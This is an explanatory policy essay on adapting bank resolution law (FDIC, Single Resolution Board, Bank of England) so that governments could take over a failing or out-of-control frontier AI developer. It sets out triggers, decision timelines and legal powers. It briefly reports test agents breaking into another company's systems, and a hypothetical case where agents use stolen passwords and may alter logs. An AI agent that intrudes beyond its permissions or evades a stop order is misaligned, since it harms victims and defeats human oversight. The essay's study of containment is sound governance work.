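# Choosing and equipping a government resolution authority for frontier AI developers

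## What a resolution authority is and why one is discussed for AI

A resolution authority is a standing public body that can take control of a failing bank, keep its essential services running, and then sell the bank or wind it down. This procedure, called resolution, follows a special law instead of ordinary bankruptcy law. Many countries created such bodies, or gave existing ones more power, after the financial crisis of 2008, when governments repeatedly had to choose between rescuing a large bank with public money and letting its collapse spread. By 2026, politicians and researchers were asking what should happen if a frontier AI developer, a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models, fails. Some have looked to bank regulation for an answer.

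### Why a failing bank gets its own procedure

Ordinary bankruptcy exists mainly to treat creditors fairly. A court freezes the company's debts, creditors file their claims, and the parties spend months or years working out who gets what. The company may keep operating during this time, as airlines have done. A bank cannot, because freezing its debts would freeze its customers' deposits. People could not pay their rent, employers could not pay wages, and depositors at other banks would panic and withdraw their money. Since every bank lends out most of what it takes in, such a run can bring down even a sound bank. The United States excludes banks from its Bankruptcy Code.

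Suppose a bank called Harbour Bank has loans and bonds with a book value of $50 billion. It owes $40 billion to depositors and $6 billion to bondholders, which leaves $4 billion for the shareholders. One Friday, after rumours of bad loans, customers request more withdrawals than the bank can pay on Monday. Its supervisor, the body that oversees it in normal times, concludes that the bank is no longer viable and will not recover. That finding is the legal condition for a takeover, known as the trigger.

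The resolution authority started work long before that Friday. Harbour had filed a resolution plan, or "living will", which ABA Banking Journal's *Banking agencies publish ‘living will’ feedback* (2026) describes as a bank's strategy for its own orderly resolution. The authority knows from the plan which computer systems carry the payments and which staff run them. When the branches close on Friday, the authority becomes the receiver and takes over the bank's rights, property and management. It dismisses the directors and keeps the staff. Over the weekend its examiners find that the assets are worth only $44 billion, and on Sunday a competitor agrees to take all $40 billion of deposits along with $40 billion of assets. On Monday the branches open and the cards work. The receiver spends the next year selling the remaining $4 billion of assets for the bondholders, who lose a third of what the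 bank owed them. The shareholders lose their entire investment, and no taxpayer money is used.

If no buyer had come forward, the authority could have moved the deposits and the good assets into a bridge bank, a temporary company under public control, and looked for a buyer later. It might instead have acted as a conservator, which runs a firm to restore it. Officials disagree about how useful bridge banks are. The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell reports that Travis Hill, as acting chairman of the US deposit insurer, called a weekend sale "generally" the best outcome and pointed to the cost and difficulty of running a bridge bank.

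### What the authority needs

The Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates national financial authorities but cannot bind them, adopted an international standard for resolution in October 2011, and G20 leaders endorsed it a month later. The current edition is *Key Attributes of Effective Resolution Regimes for Financial Institutions* (2024), and its twelve attributes have not changed since 2011. The standard was part of a response to banks that were "too big to fail". According to the FSB's *Effective Resolution Regimes and Policies*, the aim is that any financial institution can fail without severe disruption or risk to taxpayers, while its owners and creditors bear the losses.

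One of the FSB's attributes concerns the resolution authority itself, and it could also be used to assess a body that did the same job for AI. It says the law should give the authority a clear mandate by designating who holds the powers. If several bodies share them, the law should define their roles and name a lead authority where they handle parts of the same group. The authority should have operational independence, along with transparent processes and rigorous accountability, and enough expertise and resources to resolve a large, complex firm. The authority and its staff should be protected from liability for what they do, or fail to do, in good faith. The FSB also wants the authority to have unimpeded access to firms while it plans and prepares, because, as the Harbour Bank case shows, nobody can learn a payment system over a weekend.

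Under the FSB's *Key Attributes*, resolution should begin when a firm is no longer viable, or is likely to stop being viable, and has no reasonable prospect of recovery. This should happen before the firm is insolvent on its balance sheet. On the Friday, Harbour's books still showed $4 billion of shareholders' money. An authority that waited until the books showed none might have found assets worth $38 billion, too little to repay depositors in full. Once in charge, the authority should be able to replace managers, override shareholders, transfer assets without anyone's consent and set up a bridge company. Suppliers and trading partners often have contracts they can end if the firm fails, so the standard would also let the authority suspend that right briefly, for example for up to two business days.

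### Three working authorities

Congress created the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) in 1933, after thousands of American banks had failed in the Depression. The FDIC is an independent federal agency, separate from the Treasury and the central bank. It insures deposits, supervises some of the banks it insures, and acts as receiver when an insured bank fails. Congress has sometimes widened and sometimes narrowed the FDIC's authority since Continental Illinois, a large Chicago bank, failed in 1984, according to a speech from the OCC (2026), the office that supervises national banks. The widest extension came with the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, whose Title II lets the FDIC take over a whole financial group if its failure would endanger the financial system. RegReport's *Report outlines progress agency has made toward using expanded resolution powers* (2024) describes the FDIC's plan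 for doing this, which puts only the parent company into receivership and keeps its subsidiaries open. The FDIC can resolve any insured bank that fails, but only larger banks must prepare resolution plans in advance. National Mortgage News reports that the FDIC has proposed raising the threshold for its planning rule from $50 billion to $100 billion in assets, which would exempt 16 of the 48 banks now covered.

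The Single Resolution Board (SRB) is an EU agency in Brussels. EU lawmakers created it in 2014, after a debt crisis in which euro-area governments borrowed heavily to rescue their banks, and it has held full powers since January 2016. *FDIC Acting Chair Details Overhaul of Bank Resolution Framework* (Byrne) describes it as the central resolution authority of the banking union, the arrangement under which euro-area countries share the supervision and resolution of banks. The SRB covers the banks that the European Central Bank supervises directly, somewhat more than a hundred groups, and other cross-border groups in the union. National authorities handle the smaller banks and carry out the SRB's decisions under national law.

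Resolution is one of several jobs of the Bank of England, the United Kingdom's central bank. When savers queued outside the mortgage lender Northern Rock in September 2007, Britain had no special procedure for a failing bank, and five months later the government nationalised the lender. In response, Parliament passed the Banking Act 2009, which made the Bank of England the resolution authority. Its powers cover banks, building societies, the larger investment firms and clearing houses, which stand between the two sides of financial trades. The main bank supervisor, the Prudential Regulation Authority, is also part of the Bank of England, but separate departments handle supervision and resolution. The SRB, by contrast, is separate from the supervisor of its banks.

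### What there is to take over in an AI developer

A frontier AI developer has few assets that resemble a bank's loans. Its central asset is the model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone with a copy can run the model. The developer also needs enormous computing power, much of it under long contracts with other companies. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that Anthropic alone signed computing agreements worth up to $517 billion in the eleven months to August 2026. *Postpone the AI Public Offerings Until Congress Acts*, an opinion piece in Common Dreams, gives a similar total and describes about 80 per cent of it as non-cancellable. The developer also has staff who know how to train and secure the models, services that customers' software uses throughout the day, and AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks over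 many steps with tools such as a browser or a code terminal.

In a letter to the governor of California, which the Russian trade press covered in *Anthropic и OpenAI предложили разные способы остановки опасных ИИ* (2026), OpenAI wrote that an emergency might call for stopping a training run, isolating an agent, withdrawing its access to tools or networks, or suspending a service. No single company controls all of these measures, and OpenAI wanted to divide the duties among developers, computing suppliers and the companies that deploy models, according to what each operates. A developer that has published a model's weights may be unable to switch off the copies that others run.

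Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, argue that the law should regulate large developers as businesses, as it does in finance and insurance, because capability and risk now also come from the software around a model and the computing power that runs it. They are writing about everyday regulation, but their argument also gives a reason to consider the whole firm, and not only its models, in a government takeover of a developer. An order that names one model may miss the agents, tools and spare copies that make it dangerous.

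If the authority followed the Harbour Bank procedure at such a company, it would first secure the company so that nobody could copy the weights out and no agent could go on doing harm. It would then stabilise the company by paying staff and computing suppliers and keeping up the services that others rely on. After that it could hand the company back to its owners, transfer it to a buyer or a bridge company, or close it. This sequence is extrapolated from bank practice. Everything the authority did at Harbour Bank over the weekend served to keep the services running, but at an AI developer the running system may itself be the hazard, so the authority would have to decide which parts to keep running and which to stop.

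A developer could end up in this position in two ways, the first of which is running out of money. *The AI Resilience Gap* (2026) describes firms that must keep a service running but cannot replace the AI system inside it, even though that system is safe and well documented. In Internet Policy Review's *Who governs AI infrastructure when its financing fails?*, Claudia Koon Ghee Wee notes that around half of England's NHS trusts have AI tools to help review chest X-rays, and that 86 per cent of UK financial firms reported using AI in a recent survey. These figures don't show how many of the users depend on a frontier developer, since a radiology tool may come from a specialist company. But she is still right that if the provider gets into financial trouble, lenders and investors who have no contract with the hospital may decide whether the service continues.

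Many people would send such a company to ordinary bankruptcy. Luckey (2026), in *Democrats Push to Prevent Taxpayer Bailouts for AI Companies*, reports that Representatives Greg Casar and Maxine Waters put forward a nonbinding House measure to that effect on 28 October 2026, and Sherer, in *No Bailouts for Big Tech Billionaires*, urges policymakers to prepare now to resist demands for a rescue. Their worry about bailouts is sound. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, lists the prospect of a government bailout among the things that weaken a firm's incentive to take care, because it caps what the firm can lose. Resolution is also meant to remove that prospect, as it did for Harbour's shareholders. Bankruptcy is less clearly unsuitable for an AI company than for a bank, because an AI company's customers are not depositors and it could perhaps keep operating through bankruptcy,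 as airlines do. But a bankruptcy court works for the creditors, and it has no engineers to guard the model weights, which may be the most valuable asset it has to sell.

The other way a developer can fail is by losing control of its technology while staying solvent. Concern about this grew after agents being tested at OpenAI broke into another company's systems in summer 2026. The trigger used for banks does not fit this kind of failure, because a developer with record revenue can be viable in the FSB's sense while its agents are doing damage.

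### Mehta's borrowing from bank regulation

The closest published work is *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (Mehta, 2026). "Macro-prudential" regulation addresses risks that build up across a whole sector, whereas most AI safety rules cover one model or one release at a time. Mehta's proposal covers the systems that developers use internally, often before the public sees them, and it would start as a voluntary pilot. Developers, outside testers and government evaluators would report dangerous findings to a government coordinator, which would pass the reports to expert groups with prewritten response plans. Mehta takes six mechanisms from bank regulation and looks for an AI counterpart to each.

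| Mechanism in banking | Counterpart in Mehta's proposal | What already exists, according to Mehta |
|---|---|---|
| Capital buffers that grow with risk | More safety testing and independent audit for riskier systems | No full counterpart |
| Stricter rules for the most important banks | A "Systemically Important AI Institution" tier | The EU AI Act's systemic-risk category comes closest |
| Buffers that rise in a credit boom | Controls that tighten when capabilities surge | Nothing |
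| Mandatory public disclosure | Published computing use, test results and incident counts | Partial, in EU rules and developers' own reports |
| Living wills | Plans for retiring a model or shutting it down in an emergency | Partial; Anthropic's 2026 policy dropped earlier pause commitments |
| Technical capacity in central banks | A government unit with its own machine-learning experts | UK AISI, CAISSI and the EU AI Office |

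UK AISI is the British government's AI Security Institute. CAISSI, known as CAISI until autumn 2026, is the US Commerce Department unit that tests frontier models.

Three measures set the size of the buffers. The first, Effective Compute-at-Risk, estimates how much damage a misbehaving model could do. It multiplies the computing power used in training by two factors between 0 and 1, one for the model's autonomy and one for its reach into other systems. A very capable model in a sealed environment would otherwise score close to zero, so Mehta sets a small minimum for the reach factor. The second measure counts hours of expert testing, weighted by the tester's independence and access. Under Mehta's illustrative weighting, a hundred hours by a fully independent tester count as 100 if the tester can inspect the model's weights, and as 20 if the tester can only send it questions. The third scores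 how consistently a model behaves safely under pressure. Low scores on testing or consistency lead to larger buffers, meaning tighter network isolation, fewer tools, slower deployment or more audits.

Mehta acknowledges several limits to the comparison with banking. AI capability is not a quantity on a balance sheet, so auditors have no accounts to reconcile. No market continuously reprices a developer's risk. Capabilities change within weeks or quarters, while credit cycles take years. Central banks can supply cash during a panic, but no comparable remedy exists once a misaligned AI system spreads. Mehta also raises the objection that the scheme might copy bank regulation's ratios and tiers without the conditions that make them work, and so give false assurance. Mehta replies that pilot exercises would test and correct the measures before anyone relied on them. That answer is reasonable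 for a reporting system but inadequate for a takeover, because the owners could lose their company over a wrong measurement.

The larger gap is in the living wills. Harbour Bank's plan was useful because the receiver who arrived on Friday evening had the legal power to carry it out. Mehta asks developers to write shutdown plans but gives no public body the power to take over a developer and carry them out. The American version of the coordinator would combine CAISSI with the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, and Mehta acknowledges that neither has a mandate to enforce AI incident reporting. The paper also assumes that major developers will comply and leaves those that don't for later work, yet a developer that refuses to follow its own plan is the obvious case for a takeover. Mehta's warning that even a coordinator with fewer powers could abuse them is a reason for caution.

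Other proposals are more coercive, but they target models rather than companies. Under Anthropic's draft federal bill, as Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) summarises it, the Commerce Department could ask a federal judge to halt a model that posed a near-term risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. TechCentral's *The plan to stop AI from breaking the world* reports that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind has proposed a standards body to test models before release, while Anthropic's Dario Amodei prefers an agency that could block unsafe ones. Rosenbacke and colleagues ask for a supervisor with authority to stop a system. None of these bodies would run the company after its model was stopped. That could matter a good deal, because work built on a model could be disrupted overnight if the model suddenly disappeared,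 as Gary Barlet of the security company Illumio warns in ITPro's *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’*. The US government came close to demonstrating this in June 2026, when it put export controls on Anthropic's newest models. Some officials have discussed taking shares in AI companies, according to Semafor's *Trump advisers weigh structure of AI stakes*, but a shareholding would give the government none of a receiver's powers.

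A short search of work published up to early November 2026 found no proposal that names a public body with power to take over a frontier AI developer. One may well exist, since the literature on what happens when an AI company fails is new and growing quickly.

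## Who decides on a takeover and how fast

At Harbour Bank, the supervisor found on Friday that the bank was no longer viable, and the receiver took over that evening. Before a real takeover, someone must decide at least whether the trigger has occurred and whether a takeover is the right response. American, European and British lawmakers have given these decisions to different people and allowed them different amounts of time.

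### The two American routes

When an American bank fails, the authority that granted its charter ordinarily closes it and appoints the FDIC as receiver. For a national bank that authority is the OCC, and for a state bank it is the state's banking department. California's banking department, for example, closed Silicon Valley Bank in March 2023 and appointed the FDIC. Federal law does not require a court to approve the closure first. Once a bank's capital is almost gone, the law generally gives regulators 90 days to close it or justify another course. Zhang (2026), in *Too Scared to Use*, counts more than 3,500 bank failures since 1933 and compares the FDIC's Friday-to-Monday routine to a factory assembly line.

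Title II of the Dodd-Frank Act, which covers a bank's parent company and other financial firms, requires many more people to agree. Under the U.S. Code's *Systemic risk determination* section, two-thirds of the Federal Reserve's serving governors and two-thirds of the FDIC's serving directors must vote to recommend a receivership. They must explain in writing how the firm's default would affect financial stability and why bankruptcy is unsuitable. The Treasury Secretary then consults the President and makes seven findings. The main ones are that the firm is in default or in danger of it, that its failure under ordinary law would seriously harm financial stability, and that no private rescue is available. Officials call the two votes and the Secretary's decision the "three keys". If the firm is mainly a securities broker, the Securities and Exchange Commission votes in place of the FDIC, and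 for an insurer, the director of the Federal Insurance Office must approve.

If the firm's board consents, the Secretary appoints the FDIC at once. If the board refuses, the Secretary files a sealed petition with the federal district court in Washington, and the firm can oppose it at a closed hearing. Under the U.S. Code, the judge may review only whether the Secretary was "arbitrary and capricious" in finding that the company is a financial company and is in default or in danger of default. If the judge does not rule within 24 hours, the petition succeeds automatically. The firm has 30 days to appeal, but no court can suspend the receivership in the meantime. Anyone who recklessly leaks the proceedings risks five years in prison.

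### Why Title II went unused in 2023

Nobody has ever used Title II. Zhang, a law professor at the University of Michigan, thinks the panic of March 2023 showed why. He argues that a receivership deals with one firm while a panic spreads through the whole system, and that officials won't try an untested tool when a mistake could cause a recession. Silicon Valley Bank looked like a special case because more than 90 per cent of its deposits were uninsured. But rising interest rates had lowered the value of every bank's bonds, and within days depositors were running on other banks too. Officials couldn't tell whether they faced one bank's failure or a systemwide panic, and wealthy investors were publicly demanding a rescue. Officials guaranteed the uninsured deposits, and the Federal Reserve opened an emergency lending programme for all banks.

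Zhang's stronger example is Credit Suisse. A year before the bank collapsed, the Swiss supervisor had described its emergency plans as ready, and Zhang thinks its troubles were specific to the bank. The government still arranged a sale to UBS with public financial support.

Martin Gruenberg, then the FDIC's chairman, defended Title II in a speech in April 2024, two years before Zhang's article. According to RegReport, he said the FDIC had the authority, resources and capabilities to resolve one of the largest banks, and cited official findings that a resolution of Credit Suisse had been ready to carry out. He also conceded that doubts would remain until the FDIC had resolved such a bank.

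A defender could add that Silicon Valley Bank is a poor test. Title II excludes insured banks, as Zhang notes before arguing that the FDIC could have used it there. Only the parent company was eligible, and it entered ordinary bankruptcy a week later. The FDIC handled the bank through its ordinary process for insured banks, which included setting up a bridge bank. The three-key process was also not too slow. To guarantee the uninsured deposits, officials needed the same two-thirds votes and the same decision by the Treasury Secretary, and they had them by Sunday evening. That supports Zhang's second reason, because it suggests the obstacle was officials' unwillingness rather than the procedure.

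He would lower the size threshold of the Dodd-Frank regime from $250 billion to perhaps $25 billion, so that officials could gain experience on firms whose failure would do less harm. But that threshold determines which firms must write living wills. Title II has no minimum size, and smaller firms are excluded because it requires a finding that a firm's failure would threaten financial stability. Congress would have to relax that requirement as well. The need for practice also applies to AI, where any takeover law would begin with no record of use and the first case might well be the largest developer in the country.

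### The European chain and the Meroni doctrine

In the banking union, the decision on a large bank starts with its supervisor, the European Central Bank (ECB). After consulting the SRB, the ECB decides whether the bank is "failing or likely to fail". If the ECB delays, the SRB can announce that it intends to make the finding itself, and may make it three days later.

The SRB then checks that no private or supervisory measure could prevent the failure in time, and that resolution is necessary in the public interest, meaning that it would protect payments, depositors or financial stability better than ordinary insolvency would. If both conditions hold, the SRB adopts a resolution scheme, which specifies the powers to use and who bears the losses. It sends the scheme to the European Commission, the EU's executive, which has 24 hours to endorse it or object. Within the first 12 hours, the Commission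 can also ask the Council of national ministers to reject the scheme as not in the public interest or to approve a material change in the amount it draws from the common resolution fund. If the Commission objects to some other choice in the scheme, the SRB has eight hours to revise the scheme. A national authority carries out the final scheme.

The Commission and the Council are in this chain largely because of the Meroni doctrine, which comes from a 1958 Court of Justice ruling. The executive of the European Coal and Steel Community had let two private bodies run a scheme that evened out scrap metal prices, and Meroni, an Italian steelmaker, challenged the charges. The court held that an EU institution may delegate clearly defined executive tasks that it can check against objective criteria, but not discretion so wide that it amounts to making policy. The court has since applied a somewhat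 looser version of the doctrine to EU agencies. A decision to keep a bank operating and wipe out its shareholders involves a good deal of discretion, so lawmakers gave the final say to institutions that the treaties themselves establish.

The doctrine also determines whom an owner can sue. In a case brought by Sberbank of Russia, the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment of the Court (Seventh Chamber)* (2025) treated the SRB's scheme as a preparatory act that nobody can challenge on its own. Mondaq's *No standing without direct legal effect* explains that the Commission's endorsement is the binding act, and that a challenger must show that it affects them directly and individually. The SRB needs no endorsement when it decides to leave a failing bank to ordinary insolvency, and it reports that the court's Grand Chamber has confirmed this power.

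An EU agency with power to take over AI developers would face the same limit. Whether a model is too dangerous to leave with its owners is a policy judgement at least as broad as those in banking, so the Commission would probably have to approve the decision.

### Banco Popular

Banco Popular, then Spain's sixth-largest banking group with €147 billion in assets, is the only large bank that has gone through the whole European resolution process. The Single Resolution Board (2017) recorded the steps in its decision, with dates but not times. The scheme went to the Commission at 05:13 on 7 June, and the European Commission (2017) endorsed it that morning, agreeing that resolution was in the public interest.

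| 2017 | Step |
|---|---|
| 2 May | The ECB convenes a crisis group |
| 23–24 May | The SRB hires Deloitte to value the bank and asks the bank for data |
| 2 June | The ECB warns that the bank may be unable to pay its debts within a week |
| 3 June | The SRB starts looking for a buyer |
| 4–5 June | Two possible buyers sign confidentiality agreements and see the bank's data |
| 6 June | The bank's board tells the ECB that the bank is likely to fail; the ECB consults the SRB and makes the formal finding |
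| 7 June, before 05:13 | One buyer makes a binding offer and the SRB adopts the scheme |
| 7 June, 05:13 | The scheme goes to the Commission, which endorses it that morning |
| 7 June | Spain's resolution authority carries out the sale to Santander for one euro |

The formal decisions took less than two days, but the ECB and the Single Resolution Board (SRB) had been preparing for five weeks. In December 2016 the SRB had expected Popular to fail by losing capital, so it had planned to turn the bank's debt into shares. Popular ran out of cash instead. Converting debt into shares would not have raised any, so the SRB abandoned that plan and sold the whole bank. Santander took control the same day, and the SRB could announce that Popular would operate normally as part of a solvent group.

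### The British chain and Silicon Valley Bank UK

British law sets four conditions, and nobody needs a court's permission before a takeover. The Prudential Regulation Authority decides the first, that the bank is failing or likely to fail, after consulting the Bank of England's resolution officials and the Treasury. The Bank of England decides the other three after consulting the regulators and the Treasury:

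- No other action is reasonably likely to stop the bank from failing.
- Using resolution powers is necessary in the public interest, judged by objectives such as financial stability and the protection of depositors.
- Ordinary insolvency would not meet those objectives to the same extent.

The Bank of England needs the Treasury's consent if its action is likely to have implications for public funds, and only the Treasury can take a bank into temporary public ownership. Otherwise the Bank of England can decide alone. The law does not set a time limit in hours for these decisions.

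UK authorities resolved Silicon Valley Bank UK, a subsidiary of the Californian bank, in one weekend. California closed the parent on Friday 10 March 2023, late in the afternoon London time. That night the Bank of England said it intended to put the subsidiary into insolvency, because it performed no functions critical to the financial system. Depositors would have received up to £85,000 each from the deposit insurance scheme and waited for the rest. On Saturday, technology executives warned the government that their companies would not be able to pay staff. Ministers and officials spent the weekend looking for a buyer. At about 7 a.m. on Monday, the authorities announced that HSBC had bought the bank for £1. The Bank of England carried out the sale under its resolution powers, without taxpayers' money.

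Between Friday night and Monday morning, the Bank of England went from planning an insolvency to concluding that a resolution was in the public interest. By then there was a willing buyer and a clearer picture of who would suffer, though the failing bank's finances had not improved. The flexibility of the public-interest conditions worked well here, but it also means they do little to restrain a determined government. That would matter more if the target were a solvent and politically prominent AI company.

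### A finding to replace insolvency

A frontier AI developer would fall outside Title II on both points the judge can review. A company's own business makes it financial only if at least 85 per cent of its revenue comes from financial activities. It is in danger of default only if it faces bankruptcy, is losing substantially all its capital, owes more than it owns or cannot pay its bills. European and British resolution laws also apply only to financial firms.

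If the developer is running out of money, lawmakers could keep the bank trigger and change the list of companies it covers. To take over a solvent developer, the authority would need to make a different finding. None of the proposals described so far includes one for a takeover of the whole company, so the one here is extrapolated from the bank statutes. The best candidate is loss of control, meaning that the developer has lost, or is likely to lose, effective control of a system that can cause severe harm, and has no reasonable prospect of regaining it in time.

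| What must be established | Evidence | Who could verify it |
|---|---|---|
| The system can cause severe harm | Test results from before the incident | CAISSI or UK AISI |
| The developer is losing or has lost control | Agents on machines they have no permission to use, a stolen copy of the weights, or a stop command that fails | Engineers from the testing body, using the logs of computing suppliers and victims |
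| The developer cannot regain control in time | A shutdown order that the developer fails or refuses to carry out by a deadline | The same engineers, at the developer's site |
| Milder measures would not be enough | An assessment of isolating the agents or halting one model | The resolution authority |

The condition in the first row is the hardest to establish in an emergency, so the testing body should settle it beforehand. Bank authorities already do something similar. When Popular failed, the SRB started from a finding it had made six months earlier that ordinary insolvency would damage the Spanish economy. For AI, the testing body could keep a list of systems whose misuse or escape would cross a legal threshold of harm. The damage and casualty figures in Anthropic's draft bill could serve as that threshold.

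Loss of control leaves more physical evidence, but the developer's own logs may be unreliable if its agents have had access to them. Records from the computing supplier and from the companies that the agents entered are better evidence, because neither the developer nor its agents could normally edit them. Even good logs can leave doubt about whether a copy of the weights exists outside the developer's systems. The ECB also had to act on a prediction, that Banco Popular would run out of cash, but it could count the bank's cash and withdrawals. No comparable measure exists for control over an AI agent, so mistaken findings would be more common.

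A model's danger alone should not justify a takeover. If a developer has a model that could help someone attack a power grid but keeps it secure, ordinary regulation can deal with that company. The difficult case is a developer that has full control and chooses to continue something dangerous. It hasn't technically lost control, but the law should treat its refusal to obey a lawful stop order as a loss of control. The same should apply if it denies investigators access to its systems, because a developer could otherwise avoid a finding of lost control by blocking the investigation.

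### Who should certify, authorise and execute

The body that certifies the trigger should have the technical skill to judge it, so it should be a model-testing unit such as CAISI or UK AISI. American law has a precedent in Title II, which already changes the expert body depending on whether the firm is a broker or an insurer. The main objection is that testers depend on developers for early access to models and may be slow to rule against a company they work with every week. Bank supervisors are also tempted to delay, so the EU lets the resolution authority make the finding itself if the supervisor doesn't act within three days. The same rule would suit AI, with a limit of hours instead of days.

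There is a good case for letting a single cabinet minister authorise a takeover. The American requirement for two boards to vote protects owners from a hasty decision, but members of the Federal Reserve Board have no special knowledge of AI agents, and assembling them takes time. A minister can answer to the legislature for seizing a solvent company and can commit public money. Because the owners of a solvent company have far more to lose than the owners of a bankrupt bank, a judge should review the decision within 24 hours, with help from a technical adviser and the power to examine all the findings. The Title II rule that the government wins if the judge runs out of time is harder to justify when the company is solvent.

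The resolution authority should carry out the decision, and it should be separate from the certifier so that the people who want to run the company don't also write the evidence against it. If the developer's own board admits it has lost control, the judge's review could wait until after the takeover. Banco Popular's board made a similar admission to the ECB on the bank's last day.

### An incident at nine on a Saturday

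Suppose engineers at Calder, an imaginary developer with record revenue, discover at 9 a.m. on a Saturday that several hundred of its agents have broken into two other companies. The agents are using stolen passwords, and Calder cannot tell which of its internal accounts they control. Its managers refuse to shut down the affected computers because those machines also serve hospitals and banks. Under present law, all three chains would stop at the first step because Calder is neither a financial company nor short of money.

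Suppose lawmakers had extended each bank procedure to AI developers, with loss of control as the trigger. Suppose also that a testing body with access to Calder's logs certifies the loss of control by noon, and that boards and ministers need six to ten hours to meet and decide. The noon, 6 p.m. and first 10 p.m. entries rest on these assumptions. The later limits come from the existing bank laws.

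| Local time | United States (Title II) | European Union | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saturday, noon | Testing body certifies the trigger | Testing body certifies the trigger | Testing body certifies the trigger |
| Saturday, 6 p.m. | Two boards vote for a takeover | Authority adopts a scheme and sends it to the Commission | Authority finds the other conditions met, the Treasury consents to the spending, and the takeover begins |
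| Saturday, 10 p.m. | Secretary decides; Calder refuses; petition goes to court | Commission reviews the scheme | Authority is in control |
| Sunday, 6 a.m. | Court considers the petition | Last moment for the Commission to involve the Council | |
| Sunday, 6 p.m. | Court considers the petition | Last moment for an endorsement or objection | |
| Sunday, 10 p.m. | Petition succeeds if the judge has not ruled | National authority carries out the scheme | |

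The British chain takes nine hours. The American one takes 13 if Calder's board consents and up to 37 if it resists. The European chain could finish on Saturday evening if the Commission moved as quickly as it did for Popular, but it could take 33 hours, or 41 if the Commission objected and the SRB's counterpart used its eight hours to rewrite the scheme. An American version of the ordinary bank route would be faster than any of these, because one licensing official could close the company by early afternoon. But it would require a federal licence to develop frontier models, and no such licence exists.

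Even nine hours is a long time for agents that work at the speed of software. Lawmakers could separate containment from the takeover by letting the head of the resolution authority order a temporary hold as soon as the testing body certifies the trigger. EU law similarly already lets authorities freeze a failing bank's payments until the end of the next business day while they decide what to do. At Calder, the hold would cut the affected computers off from the internet, cancel the stolen passwords and forbid anyone to delete logs. Hospitals and banks that use those computers would lose service unless Calder could move them to clean machines, so the order should lapse quickly if nobody confirms it. A 48-hour limit starting at noon on Saturday would be long enough for all three chains, because the slowest ends at 2 a.m. on Monday.

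## Legal powers before and after a takeover

The temporary hold at Calder would give officials time to decide, but someone would still have to get into the building, take charge of the company and make its suppliers cooperate. Bank authorities have statutory powers for almost all of these steps.

The FDIC's powers over an insured bank come mainly from section 11 of the Federal Deposit Insurance Act (FDI Act). For a larger financial group, the FDIC would use section 210 of the Dodd-Frank Act. The banking union's two main laws are the Single Resolution Mechanism Regulation, which sets out the SRB's powers, and the Bank Recovery and Resolution Directive, which requires every EU country to give its national authority matching powers. The British powers are in the Banking Act 2009.

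| Power | United States | Banking union | United Kingdom (Banking Act) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demand information | FDI Act s. 9(a); by subpoena after a takeover, s. 11(d)(2)(I) | Regulation Art. 34 | From s. 83ZA |
| Enter premises | Through bank examinations, FDI Act s. 10(b) | Regulation Arts 36–37 | With a warrant, from s. 83ZA |
| Order obstacles removed | Dodd-Frank s. 165(d), jointly with the Federal Reserve | Regulation Art. 10; Directive Art. 17 | s. 3A |
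| Take over rights and management | Automatic: FDI Act s. 11(d)(2)(A)–(B); Dodd-Frank s. 210(a)(1)(A)–(B) | Directive Arts 63(1)(b) and 72 | By transferring shares or property, ss. 15 and 33, or appointing an administrator, s. 62B |
| Dismiss directors | Dodd-Frank s. 206; at a bank, the receiver takes over their powers | Directive Arts 34(1)(c) and 63(1)(l) | s. 20 |
| Keep staff | No power to compel them | No power to compel them, but managers must assist, Directive Art. 34(1)(d) | No power to compel them |
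| Transfer assets without consent | FDI Act s. 11(d)(2)(G); Dodd-Frank s. 210(a)(1)(G) | Regulation Art. 24; Directive Arts 38 and 63 | ss. 11, 33 and 34 |
| Create a bridge company | FDI Act s. 11(n); Dodd-Frank s. 210(h) | Regulation Art. 25; Directive Arts 40–41 | s. 12 |
| Hold suppliers to their contracts | FDI Act s. 11(e)(13); Dodd-Frank s. 210(c)(13) | Directive Arts 68 and 71 | ss. 48Z and 70C |
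| Protect officials from lawsuits | Federal Tort Claims Act | EU protocol on immunities; Directive Art. 3(12) | s. 244 |

### Before a bank fails

All three authorities can demand information while a bank is still healthy. The U.S. Code allows the FDIC to examine banks and require reports from them. Larger banks also provide information through their resolution plans, under a rule that FDIC (2024) dates to 2012. The SRB can question a bank's employees and any company the bank has outsourced work to. SRB inspectors may arrive unannounced, though in some countries they need a court's permission first.

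Under the U.S. Code, American regulators may also put a bank into receivership, even if it is solvent, for hiding its records, refusing to show them to an examiner, or wilfully violating a final cease-and-desist order. This is a useful precedent for treating an AI developer's refusal to obey a stop order, or to admit investigators, as grounds for a takeover.

European and British authorities have more power than American ones to change a bank before it fails. If the SRB finds a serious obstacle to resolving a bank, the bank normally has four months to propose a remedy. If the proposal is inadequate, the SRB can have the national authority order the bank to sell assets, stop an activity or change its legal structure. The Bank of England can give similar directions. In the United States, the Federal Reserve and the FDIC must jointly find a large group's resolution plan deficient before they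 can restrict its growth or activities, and they must then wait two years before ordering it to sell anything. In December 2016 they barred Wells Fargo from creating international banking units and acquiring non-bank subsidiaries until it corrected its plan.

### After the takeover

As soon as the FDIC becomes receiver, it automatically acquires all the rights and powers of the bank and of its shareholders, officers and directors, and it can run the business in the bank's name. EU national authorities can take the same kind of control. The Bank of England usually uses a written instrument to transfer the bank's shares or property to someone else, as when it sold Silicon Valley Bank UK to HSBC. If another law obstructs the Bank of England's use of its powers, section 75 of the Banking Act lets the Treasury amend that law by order, even retrospectively.

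Under the FDI Act, the FDIC can take over an insured bank as conservator and try to restore the business. Under Title II, it can only be a receiver and must wind the company up. It must also end the shareholders' rights against the company's assets, except their right to payment. The receivership can last three years, with two possible one-year extensions and more time only to finish lawsuits. A solvent AI developer might be fit to return to its owners once engineers had contained the danger, so the FDI Act's conservatorship is a better model for it than Title II.

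A resolution authority can replace directors more easily than it can keep staff. Title II requires the FDIC to remove the directors responsible for the failure, and EU law requires the authority to replace management unless the existing managers are needed. No authority can force employees to stay, but it can keep paying them, and in the EU it can require former managers to help.

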